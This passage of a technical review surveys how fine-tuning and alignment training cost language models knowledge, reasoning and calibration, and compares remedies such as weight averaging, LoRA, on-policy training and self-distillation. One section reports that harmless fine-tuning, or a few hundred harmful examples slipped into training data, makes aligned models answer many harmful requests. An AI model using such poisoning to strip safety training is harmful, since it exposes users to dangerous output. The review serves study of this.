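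That experiment used a single model, which is now old. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the design on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the smallest model on 8,000 well-known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts. When they trained it on known facts alone, accuracy stayed at about 96 per cent.

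The model may have learned to guess, as in Kang and colleagues' experiments, or the new facts may have interfered with the old ones. Kaplan and colleagues compared these two explanations for such a fall by teaching models invented facts, some about places with plausible names such as "Bergadena" and others about random strings of characters. If training merely taught guessing, both kinds should do similar harm. The plausible names caused forgetting that grew sharply with the number of new facts, whereas the random strings caused almost none, even at a million facts. This favours interference between similar names, but it doesn't rule out guessing, since a model trained on random strings could learn to guess only when a name looks odd.

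Ordinary instruction data did less damage. Kaplan and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on held-out facts ended 2.6 points below its level before training and 7.4 points below the highest level any of their Alpaca runs reached.

### Safety training and reasoning

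Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether teaching these models to refuse harmful requests makes them reason worse. They took three open-weight models with 32 billion parameters, all built on the same Qwen model, and gave each one supervised safety training on 1,000 examples, repeated five times.

They compared two kinds of safety data. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of "thinking" and an immediate refusal. SafeChain contains long chains of thought about the request. The results for one of the models, s1.1-32B, are percentages:

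| Version | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA (doctoral-level science) | MATH-500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| With DirectRefusal added | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| With SafeChain added | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but average accuracy on the three reasoning tests fell by 31 points, to below its level before any reasoning training. With SafeChain, average accuracy fell by 7 points, and the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful questions. The AIME figures are rough because the test has only 30 problems, and SafeChain's drop there is equal to three of them.

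The other two models complicate the comparison. In the one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by only 1 point. SafeChain's text also came from a DeepSeek-R1 model, and Huang and colleagues suggest that training on text close to a model's own does less damage. But SafeChain also improved safety less in this model, reducing harmful answers only from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. In the third model, LIMO, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by 8 points without improving safety, as harmful answers went from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent.

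These losses may not be losses of knowledge. DirectRefusal trains a model to reason briefly in fixed wording. If the model did the same in competition mathematics, it would fail problems it still had the knowledge to solve. But short reasoning alone may not explain the losses. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which safety data with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (November 2026) defined the safety tax as any fall in reasoning performance compared with the model before safety training, and proposed rewards designed to avoid it.

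### A wider set of tests

Thede and colleagues tested for losses across the broadest range of abilities. They used seven models: Qwen 3 at 4, 14 and 80 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 at 8 billion, Llama 3.3 at 70 billion, and Gemma 3 at 4 and 12 billion. They trained each with SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO, using legal data in one set of runs and medical data in another. SFT used 60,000 examples, half of them from the domain, and DPO used 126,000 preference pairs, 40 per cent of them from the domain. Each stage ran for one epoch. The models' developers had already aligned all seven, so the results concern later adaptation rather than first alignment.

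The tests come from 28 benchmarks and cover what a model can do when well prompted, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions. The table gives the average change in score for each model family after SFT on legal data, as a percentage of the starting score.

| Ability | Change after SFT on legal data |
|---|---|
| **What the model can do** | |
| Facts, mathematics and code | Llama −4.3, Gemma −11.3, Qwen stable |
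| Multi-step reasoning | Llama −8.2, Qwen largely unaffected |
| Using information in the prompt | less than 5 in every family |
| Keeping to the evidence | less than 5 in every family |
| Coping with unfamiliar kinds of question | Llama −6.3, Gemma −1.9 |
| Working in other languages | Llama −29.4, Gemma largely unaffected |
| **What it does by default** | |
| Attempting incomplete requests | Llama −17.5, Gemma −54.9 |
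| Covering the main points | Llama −14.1, Gemma −18.5, Qwen −0.9 |
| Length of answers | Llama −35.8, Gemma −39.3, Qwen −3.4 |
| Use of lists, tables and emojis | Llama −41.3, Gemma −46.5, Qwen −6.9 |
| **How it carries out instructions** | |
| Following explicit instructions | Llama −13.5, Gemma −2.9, Qwen −2.1 |
| Producing a required format | Llama −9.2, others less than 5 |
| Using tools | Llama −7.2 |
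| Keeping commitments across turns | Llama −16.6, Gemma −10.2 |
| Handling long documents | largely stable |
| Citing the right sources | −4.6 to −8.2 across the families |

The suite also covers reworded questions, claims that go beyond a reference answer, and refusal of unsafe requests. Even DPO made the models more likely to comply with unsafe requests, and Llama's score on refusal fell by 7.1 per cent.

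The falls in answer length and formatting are weak evidence of lost ability, and so is the figure of −54.9 per cent. Thede and colleagues measured it on long prompts after cutting off the last 100 tokens, which included the question. The score counts attempts to respond, but declining to answer may be sensible when the question is missing. The falls in reasoning, other languages and multi-turn conversation are more worrying, because few users would want them.

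The 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores fell by 16.4 per cent on tests in other languages and rose by 0.4 per cent on MMLU-Pro. The language tests consist of school mathematics in ten languages and reading comprehension in six. The model gained little from the training, as none of the three recipes changed its score on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, by even 1 per cent.

SFT did far more damage than DPO, but in the main runs it also used a learning rate five times as high. Thede and colleagues therefore ran a further comparison with the same learning rate, batch size, number of examples and share of legal data. DPO still lowered scores by only about 2.5 per cent on average, against 12.7 per cent for SFT. DPO also raised Llama 3.1 8B's LegalBench score by 15.4 per cent, against 9.6 per cent for SFT, so it did not do less damage simply because it taught the models less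 law. The comparison covers only one way of running SFT, and the result may not hold for others. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that SFT causes far less forgetting than people think.

The medical results show how much the SFT data matter. An automated judge compared the models' answers to patients' questions before and after training. It preferred the answers given after SFT in 9 to 42 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and those given after DPO in 69 to 89 per cent. SFT had therefore made the models worse at answering patients' questions, which was part of what it was meant to improve. Its medical data included flashcards and classification exercises, whereas the DPO data came from preferences between answers like those in the test.

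Running DPO after SFT recovered some of the performance lost in SFT. Llama's loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5 to 1.7 per cent, and its coverage of the main points rose from 14.1 per cent below the starting level to 4.8 per cent above it. Thede and colleagues caution that a recovered score could reflect padding or rigid answers. In a smaller trial on three models, reinforcement learning with a legal reward model caused an average loss of about 4 per cent, much closer to the loss from DPO than to that from SFT.

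Larger models did not forget less overall, although smaller ones lost more of their ability to cite sources. Comparisons between models can mislead because the losses are percentages of each model's starting score. A four-point fall counts as 5 per cent from a score of 80 but 10 per cent from a score of 40, so a stronger model looks more stable.

Thede and colleagues also tried several remedies on the medium-sized models:

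- Replacing the legal mixture with general instruction data did not reliably help. It protected the models better against reworded questions but slightly increased the losses in mathematics and reasoning.
- Leaving out the general half of the legal mixture also had mixed effects, so the forgetting did not come simply from specialised data.
- Merging the trained weights with the original ones reduced forgetting, but it also reduced the gain in legal performance.
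- LoRA made the same trade. A higher rank or learning rate taught the model more law and made it forget more.

They conclude that none of these methods separates learning from forgetting. Their evidence is weaker than it appears, because SFT had raised the LegalBench scores of two of the three medium-sized models by less than 2 per cent, which left little gain to preserve.

### Losing safety training instead

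Later fine-tuning can also weaken the effects of alignment. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, reasoning training raised s1.1-32B's share of harmful answers from 16.7 to 60.4 per cent before any safety training took place. Hou and colleagues describe a benchmark on which aligned models became less safe and less capable in general after training on a sequence of new tasks.

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, measured how fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless tasks affects the rate of harmful answers. They fine-tuned five chat models with 2 to 13 billion parameters on five datasets, including database queries and dialogue summaries, and then asked each model 700 harmful questions. Their headline result, a rise in harmful answers from 11.7 to 21.3 per cent, is the worst of the 25 combinations and comes from Mistral 7B trained to write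 shell commands. The two Llama 2 models never exceeded 1.3 per cent on clean data, Gemma 2B became slightly safer, and Qwen 7B stayed below 5 per cent.

When Yang and colleagues added 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs to about 77,000 database examples, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen answered 45 to 51 per cent of the harmful questions. Adding 100 pairs had little effect on the Llama models, but with 500 they answered 53 and 57 per cent. The best of five filters removed 1,108 of 1,500 harmful pairs, but the Llama models still answered about 28 per cent of the harmful questions when trained with the remaining 392.

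Anyone who has kept the original model can reverse much of this loss. Yang and colleagues copied a small share of the original weights back into 125 fine-tuned models, which cut the average rate of harmful answers from 33.3 to 1.7 per cent and reduced performance on the new tasks by 2.9 per cent.

### Differences from training at a leading laboratory

Each of these experiments compares a model with its own earlier version, which is good evidence that the training caused the changes. Most isolate one or two stages of training with a fixed dataset, which makes the cause clear but differs from how a leading laboratory builds an assistant. DeepSeek's report on R1, which Huang and colleagues quote, describes a second stage of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness that works on the model's reasoning "simultaneously". Huang and colleagues' own safety stage used supervised training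 on harmful questions alone. Their 31-point loss can happen when nothing in the data reinforces continued reasoning, and a developer who mixes in mathematics problems should expect a smaller loss.

Laboratories can also choose fine-tuning examples that match what the model already knows. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta's developers did this with the instruction data for Llama 3, which would avoid much of the damage from unknown facts. A developer who watches test scores would stop training long before the fiftieth pass through the data.

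Other differences could make the true loss larger. Hou and colleagues argue that researchers should measure forgetting over the whole sequence of training stages, since each stage can erode what earlier ones established. Only the InstructGPT and Anthropic experiments followed a laboratory's own assistant from its base model, and that was in 2022, when alignment training was much lighter. Thede and colleagues' legal mixtures were developed for industrial use, and training on them is closer to what a customer does to a finished model than to what its maker did.

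## Controlled experiments that reduce the loss

The size of most of these losses depended on the data, the learning rate or the training method. This is the best argument against giving up fine-tuning, because a team that can fine-tune a model with little damage has less need for an alternative. But a remedy can reduce forgetting simply by making the model learn less, so it is useful only if it preserves most of the alignment gain.

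### Mixing pretraining text into RLHF

OpenAI's remedy for InstructGPT, called PPO-ptx, adds a third term to the RLHF objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pre}}}\left[\log\pi(z)\right]$$

Here $z$ is a passage from the pretraining text $D_{\mathrm{pre}}$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. This term is the old loss $L_A$ with its sign reversed, so training penalizes updates that would raise that loss. Adding the term brought InstructGPT's SQuAD score back to GPT-3's level without lowering human raters' approval.

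The added text protects only the abilities that it exercises. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tried the same idea on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model with public pretraining data. They added up to four times as much pretraining text as alignment text, or about 1.6 billion tokens, which is little more than a thousandth of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the full collection. The added text protected reading comprehension better than averaging weights, a simpler remedy, but it protected performance on common-sense questions and translation less well. They suspect that such a small sample underrepresents some abilities.

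Few outside teams can copy PPO-ptx exactly, because most developers of open-weight models do not publish their pretraining data. General instruction data, a possible substitute, did not reliably prevent forgetting in Thede and colleagues' experiments in the legal domain.

### Averaging the weights from before and after

Weight averaging starts when training is over. It takes the model from before RLHF and the model from after it, and sets every weight somewhere between the two:

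$$\theta=\alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{after}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{before}}$$

The curvature formula suggests why this can work. Suppose both losses are quadratic, with the old loss at its minimum before RLHF and the alignment loss at its minimum afterwards. Because each loss rises slowly near its minimum, a model with weights halfway between those before and after RLHF has a quarter of the forgetting but keeps three quarters of the alignment gain.

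Lin and colleagues propose a different explanation. Two models may use partly different features of the input to do the same task, and each feature sometimes fails. An averaged model can use both sets of features, which are less likely to fail together. Lin and colleagues prove this for a simplified classifier, in which averaging helps more when the two tasks are similar.

In their main experiment, Lin and colleagues tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations and then aligned it in ten rounds. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer for each prompt, and the model trained on those answers. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation worsened steadily, while common-sense scores rose and then fell. Lin and colleagues compared averaging the weights from before and after alignment with early stopping, LoRA, and penalties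 for changing the weights or the outputs. With every method, preserving ability meant a lower reward, but averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others. It also did better than a stronger KL penalty when they used PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT.

They recommend $\alpha=0.2$, which they report reduced the alignment tax without hurting alignment. By the formula, this value keeps only a fifth of the change RLHF made to the weights. In the quadratic example it would keep 36 per cent of the alignment gain, so the reported result is surprisingly good. It also fits poorly with the loss of reward in their main comparison. Trying several values is safer than relying on 0.2, and it takes little compute because averaging needs no further training.

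The layer-wise version gives each part of the network its own ratio:

$$\theta^{[k]}=\alpha_k\,\theta^{[k]}_{\mathrm{after}}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\theta^{[k]}_{\mathrm{before}},\qquad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k=\alpha$$

Lin and colleagues adopted this version after finding that averaging only the first eight of the model's 26 layers improved both the reward and the test scores. Early layers handle basic features of language that many tasks share. The method splits the layers into three groups and chooses the averaging ratios that make about 2,000 highly rated answers from the aligned model most probable. Six or nine groups worked slightly less well.

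They also applied it to Zephyr-7B-β, a public model already aligned with DPO. Its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, rose from 8.1 to 9.3 per cent. Reading comprehension rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. The gains were small, but here the remedy did not reduce measured alignment.

The "before" model in these experiments had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so averaging with it can't restore anything that stage erased. The tests also provide little evidence about knowledge of obscure facts, since they cover reading, translation and common-sense or school-level questions.

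### Restricting training with LoRA

LoRA can change each weight matrix in only a few directions, which might preserve more of the model's original behaviour. According to a summary in Uemura and Suzuki's *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), Biderman and colleagues (2024) found that instruction tuning for code caused less forgetting with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and left the model's outputs more varied. The title of Biderman and colleagues' paper, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, indicates that LoRA also learns less from the new training.

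The same trade-off appears in alignment training. Lin and colleagues tried LoRA at ranks from 16 to 512. When they applied it only to the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, only rank 512 aligned the model reasonably well. When they included the attention blocks, rank 16 was enough. LoRA reduced the alignment tax but generally gave a worse trade-off than averaging. Unexpectedly, with PPO, LoRA could sometimes get further than full training, which often collapsed before the model reached its best reward.

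Forgetting less is not enough reason to recommend LoRA, because stopping full fine-tuning early also reduces forgetting. It is more useful to compare models that have learned equally well. In Thede and colleagues' experiments in the legal domain, neither LoRA nor any other remedy tested reduced forgetting without also reducing learning.

### Training on the model's own answers

The largest reductions in forgetting come from on-policy training, in which the model learns from answers it has just written. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared this with SFT on answers from Llama 3.3 70B. They trained on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). For the on-policy training, they used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and scores each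 relative to the others, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and training task | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on the task | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
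| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO caused almost no loss, but it gained about 7 points less than SFT on instruction following. The losses are averages that include two safety tests, so they do not measure knowledge alone. Some of them may also reflect changes in answer format. After SFT on Countdown, Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6 per cent to zero, but a model that has learned to reply with equations could lose every comparison without forgetting any facts.

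Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, reached the same result with a fairer comparison. They trained dozens of copies of Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, varied the settings, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on six general tests hardly moved with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most sharply for mathematics. SFT produced the same trade-off in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

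The difference comes from the source of the training answers. Lambert explains that SFT samples from the target distribution, whereas reinforcement learning samples from the model itself. Suppose a model answers a kind of question correctly 80 per cent of the time: 50 per cent in wording A, 29 per cent in wording B and 1 per cent in wording C. Training on its own correct answers removes the wrong ones and keeps the relative proportions of the rest, so A rises to 62.5 per cent, B to about 36 and C to just over 1. The KL divergence from the starting model is 0.22. Training on outside answers that all use wording C could also make the model right every time, but the divergence would be 4.6. The model would have learned a new way of writing along with the task, and the weights that produce its wording also affect its other answers.

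*RL's Razor* proves that, with a right-or-wrong reward, reinforcement learning converges to the always-correct distribution closest to the starting one. The proof depends on mathematical conditions that neural networks do not generally meet. It also covers only the new task, so experiments are needed to test whether staying close to the starting distribution on that task protects other abilities.

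To test this, the same researchers taught a small network to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. A label counted as correct if it and the digit were both even or both odd, so the network could reach a perfect score in many different ways. Divergence on the digits explained 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34 and 58 per cent. In the language models, divergence explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting.

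In one experiment, researchers calculated which correct labels would keep a network closest to its starting outputs, and used those labels for supervised fine-tuning. This network forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore preserve old abilities if its examples stay close enough to what the model would already produce.

Chen and colleagues ruled out two other explanations. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that does not compare answers within a group, learned less than those trained with GRPO but also forgot little. In *RL's Razor*, training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as GRPO, while an offline method that also used wrong answers gave results similar to SFT.

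To limit forgetting, the training answers need to come from a recent version of the model. When Chen and colleagues generated answers once from the starting model and trained on the correct ones, forgetting was severe. A 1-billion-parameter Llama trained this way on MMLU lost 34.6 points on other tasks. The simple KL explanation does not easily account for this, since the filtered answers came from the distribution closest to the starting model. Yet the trained model moved far from the starting model, perhaps because it memorised the few fixed answers it was repeatedly trained on. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data largely solved the problem. On two Qwen models, this less compute-intensive method matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting.

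### Limits of on-policy training for alignment

Divergence also predicts forgetting less reliably than the results in *RL's Razor* suggest. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two across their 1-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter models. When they trained the Llama model on MMLU, SFT on the larger model's answers caused more divergence but less forgetting than SFT on the Llama model's own answers. The correlation pools tasks whose typical divergences differ more than tenfold, so it could be stronger within a single task.

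Both studies started from models that could already follow instructions and used tasks with checkable answers. Alignment training usually optimises a reward learned from human preferences, and the results there have been worse. OpenAI's RLHF was on-policy and had a KL penalty, but without the added pretraining text it lowered InstructGPT's SQuAD score much further than SFT had. Lin and colleagues' ten rounds of training also used fresh answers from the model being trained, but reading comprehension still declined as the reward rose.

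A simulation by Chen and colleagues offers a possible reason. They represented a model's outputs as a mixture of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one fairly near the new task. An on-policy objective moved the second curve to the target and left the first almost unchanged. When they placed the target further away, the same objective began to damage the first curve. A reward for a different tone or for longer answers may also pull a model far from its usual outputs. In a small trial by Thede and colleagues, training with a learned legal reward also caused some forgetting, though far less than SFT did.

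### Learning from examples through self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but many teams have only example answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which uses such examples for on-policy training. One model acts as both student and teacher. The student receives only the question and writes an answer. The teacher receives the question and an example answer, and computes the probability of each possible next token at every point in the student's text. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student learns from the example without having to copy it.

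This works only if the model can learn from an example in its prompt. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 42 per cent of the problems without an example and all of them with the relevant example in its prompt. The teacher's outputs also diverged less from the original model's (0.68) than those of a model after ordinary SFT (1.26).

Models trained with SDFT on science, tool use or medicine were more accurate on the new task than models trained with SFT, and showed no significant loss on the six general tests used in *RL's Razor*. When one model learned all three tasks in turn, SDFT preserved the earlier skills, whereas with SFT each skill declined once training moved to another task. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some loss of earlier abilities remains with SDFT.

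They also taught the model facts about natural disasters in 2025, after its training data ended. SDFT answered 89 per cent of the questions with every detail correct, compared with 80 per cent for SFT. On questions that required using the facts indirectly, SDFT scored 98 per cent and SFT 80 per cent. Placing the correct article in the prompt, with no training, gave 91 per cent on the first set of questions and 100 per cent on the second.

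SDFT might avoid the damage that Huang and colleagues found when they trained reasoning models on short refusals. In one experiment, Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, was trained on medical answers that contained no reasoning. SFT shortened its responses by 29 per cent and lowered its accuracy from 31.2 to 23.5 per cent, while SDFT shortened them by 9 per cent and raised accuracy to 43.7 per cent. The experiment did not include refusals, so it did not test whether SDFT can teach them without suppressing reasoning.

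Uemura and Suzuki offer a theory of why self-distillation overwrites less than SFT. They model reasoning as a route through a graph with many routine steps and a few difficult ones. A hint identifies only the difficult steps, so self-distillation changes the model's choices only at those steps. SFT on a complete route changes every step along it, including routine steps that an earlier task needed done differently. Their proof assumes that each step has its own parameters, but a real language model shares weights between steps, so changing one step can affect others.

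Self-distillation has failed under some conditions. In tests by Shenfeld and colleagues, SDFT did worse than SFT on a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak at learning from examples to be a useful teacher. SDFT scored 4 points higher than SFT at 7 billion parameters and 7 points higher at 14 billion. It also struggled to train a model to write out its reasoning when the model did not already do so. Teaching a base model to behave as an assistant may be a similarly large change, which none of the experiments tested. The student sometimes learned to use phrases such as "Based on the text" even though it was given no text.

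*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for a closely related method, self-distillation policy optimisation, whose teacher sees feedback on the student's attempts instead of an example answer. It caused more forgetting than GRPO over a series of tasks and sometimes collapsed. Since the teacher and the student were the same model, errors in one could reinforce errors in the other. SDFT's teacher also follows the student's weights, through a moving average, so it could have the same problem, although this result is not a failed replication of SDFT. Wang and colleagues conclude that on-policy data alone does not prevent forgetting, and that self-distillation needs a stable teacher.

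### Choosing safer preference pairs

Kim and colleagues keep DPO as it is and remove the preference pairs that seem most likely to cause damage. Their method, BALIGN, scores every pair on three measures of risk:

- The reference margin is the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer under the starting model, minus the same figure for the rejected answer. If it is large and positive, the model already favours the right answer and has little to learn. If it is large and negative, training must overturn a strong tendency.
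- The length difference compares the two answers in tokens. DPO adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens, so a large difference in length can outweigh a difference in quality.
- Word overlap compares the pair with samples from general tests and gives rare words more weight. Kim and colleagues expected pairs with high overlap to interfere with the weights that those tests rely on.

To check the measures, they sorted Anthropic's public preference data into five equal buckets by each measure and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each bucket. "Loss" in the table is the average fall in score on five tests of knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, code and mathematics. "Gain" is the rise in preference accuracy, the share of new pairs in which the model assigns the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Both are in percentage points.

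| Risk bucket | Margin: loss | Margin: gain | Length: loss | Length: gain | Overlap: loss | Overlap: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.08 | 3.33 | 0.38 | 3.20 | 0.95 | 3.80 |
| Second | 0.37 | 3.46 | 0.82 | 2.95 | 1.43 | 3.93 |
| Third | 0.52 | 4.02 | 1.77 | 2.26 | 0.73 | 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 3.33 | 1.35 | 3.20 | 0.84 | 2.61 |
| Highest | 3.48 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 3.12 | 0.85 | 1.67 |

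The reference margin predicts forgetting most clearly. The fifth of the data with the riskiest margins caused over 40 times as much forgetting as the safest fifth, and taught the model less. Length difference also predicts forgetting, though less regularly. Word overlap does not, contrary to the argument about interference, but pairs with high overlap did teach the model less about human preferences.

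BALIGN puts the three scores on a common scale, adds them up and trains on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest total. On the harmlessness data, full training lowered Llama's general ability by 5.42 points and raised its preference accuracy by 8.67. BALIGN lowered general ability by 0.93 points and raised accuracy by 10.82. Training on a random 5 per cent of the data lowered general ability by 1.08 points and raised accuracy by 7.00, so nearly all the protection came from using less data, and careful selection mainly improved preference accuracy. Selection made more difference to forgetting in Qwen 2.5 7B, which lost 1.49 points with all the harmlessness data, 0.70 with a random sample and 0.13 with BALIGN.

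Preference accuracy tests whether a model ranks existing answers correctly, not whether it writes better ones, so a gain of 10.82 points may overstate the change a user would notice. BALIGN also measures word overlap against samples from the same kinds of test that Kim and colleagues use to evaluate it, so its effect on other abilities is less certain.

### Remedies for teams with little compute

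Averaging needs the least compute of the remedies for a team that can download both the pre-alignment and aligned versions of a model. The team only has to combine the weights and test a few values of $\alpha$, as Lin and colleagues did with Zephyr. The layer-wise version adds a small search for the ratios. A team that fine-tunes a model itself can use either version if it keeps a copy of the starting weights.

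Training on fewer preference pairs reduces both forgetting and compute. BALIGN's scores require at most one forward pass of the data through the starting model and no gradients. A random subset is worth trying first, because it achieved most of the reduction in forgetting for Llama. LoRA also lowers hardware requirements, though it reduces forgetting partly by learning less.

On-policy methods need more computation because the model has to generate text throughout training. In *RL's Razor*, GRPO used 64 answers per prompt, while Chen and colleagues used five and needed up to eight H100 processors. SDFT generates one answer per prompt but still took about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times as long. If the model is small, the result may be worse than with SFT despite the extra computation. Generating fresh answers once per pass, as Chen and colleagues did, is a reasonable compromise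 when a program can check which answers are correct.

Hosted training removes the need to own the hardware. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service that trains open-weight models of 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters and includes an SDFT recipe. The company reports that Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on tool use was 42.9 per cent before training, 63.2 per cent after SFT and 70.6 per cent after SDFT, but it gives no figures for what the model forgot.

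Older remedies for forgetting are harder for a small team to use. According to *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), replaying old data may require data the team lacks, penalties on weight changes can add storage and computation, and methods that alter the network often need separate components for each task. PPO-ptx also replays old data and adds the expense of RLHF, so it suits the laboratory that pretrained the model far better than the laboratory's customers.

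## Tests on finished models: how much was lost and whether it can be recovered

Most people receive a model after its developer has aligned it, and they rarely know which precautions the developer took. When the base version is also available, researchers can test both on the same questions. This measures the combined effect of everything the developer did to the base model, which most of the controlled experiments did not, but it can't show which stage caused a change. A lower score could also mean either that the model has lost the information or that it has only stopped producing it.

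### GPT-4 before and after alignment

In *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI compared GPT-4's base model with the version after RLHF on a set of exams. The base model averaged 73.7 per cent and the RLHF version 74.0 per cent, though scores rose on some exams and fell on others. RLHF also greatly improved the score on TruthfulQA, a test that pairs questions with appealing but false answers. OpenAI had not checked whether its RLHF data contained questions from that test, so the improvement may be overstated.

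Post-training made the model's calibration worse. On part of MMLU, OpenAI compared the probability that the model assigned to each of the four answer letters with how often that letter was correct. The two matched closely for the base model, but much less closely after post-training. Preference training can have this effect even when it fully optimizes its objective.

It is hard to know whether newer models have the same problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, read the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3, and found no calibration figures in any of them. The paper argues that instruction tuning and RLHF generally harm calibration, but it contains no new experiments, and its evidence includes the GPT-4 result.

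Some of this damage may be repairable. According to work that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite, the confidence an instruction-tuned model states in words is sometimes better calibrated than its token probabilities. An overconfident model can also still be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, in which case a user with enough test questions could work out how much to lower its confidence scores. Rescaling cannot help if the scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

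### Counting the answers that changed

GPT-4's steady average could conceal many changes. A model that answers 74 questions in 100 correctly before and after training may have kept the same 74, or it may have lost 20 of them and gained 20 others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared the answers one by one. With $N$ questions, they define forgetting $F$ and its opposite, backward transfer $BT$, as

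$$F=\frac{N_{\text{right}\to\text{wrong}}}{N},\qquad BT=\frac{N_{\text{wrong}\to\text{right}}}{N}$$

Average accuracy changes by $BT-F$, so it stays the same when gains equal losses. Harmon and colleagues argue that gains do not cancel losses when the questions test separate facts, because remembering one president does not make up for forgetting another.

On multiple-choice tests, some answers change by luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options. A model with accuracy $a$ has then guessed correctly on a share $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of the questions. To estimate how many right answers turned wrong by chance, they multiply this share by the error rate after training:

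$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,\left(1-a_{\text{after}}\right)$$

They subtract the result from $F$. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80 to 70 per cent because 10 per cent of the answers turn wrong and none turn right, so $F$ is 10 per cent. Lucky guesses made up 6.7 per cent of the original answers. Multiplying that by the later error rate of 30 per cent gives 2 per cent, which leaves 8 per cent as forgetting. The paper gives "about 6%" for this example, which does not follow from its formula.

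The correction may be too small. Lucky guesses fall on questions the model doesn't know. If it still doesn't know them after training, it will get three quarters of them wrong, not 30 per cent, and luck could then explain 5 points of the 10. The models also generated their answers with some randomness, so even an unchanged model would change some answers. INTELLECT-2 gives a rough idea of how many. Harmon and colleagues suspect that its training barely changed the original model, and it lost 1.3 per cent of answers and gained 1.4 per cent. This noise is probably greater in weaker models, which guess more often.

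The table gives corrected figures for several models, each compared with its base model, as percentages of all questions.

| Model after training | Known before training | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct | 50.2 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
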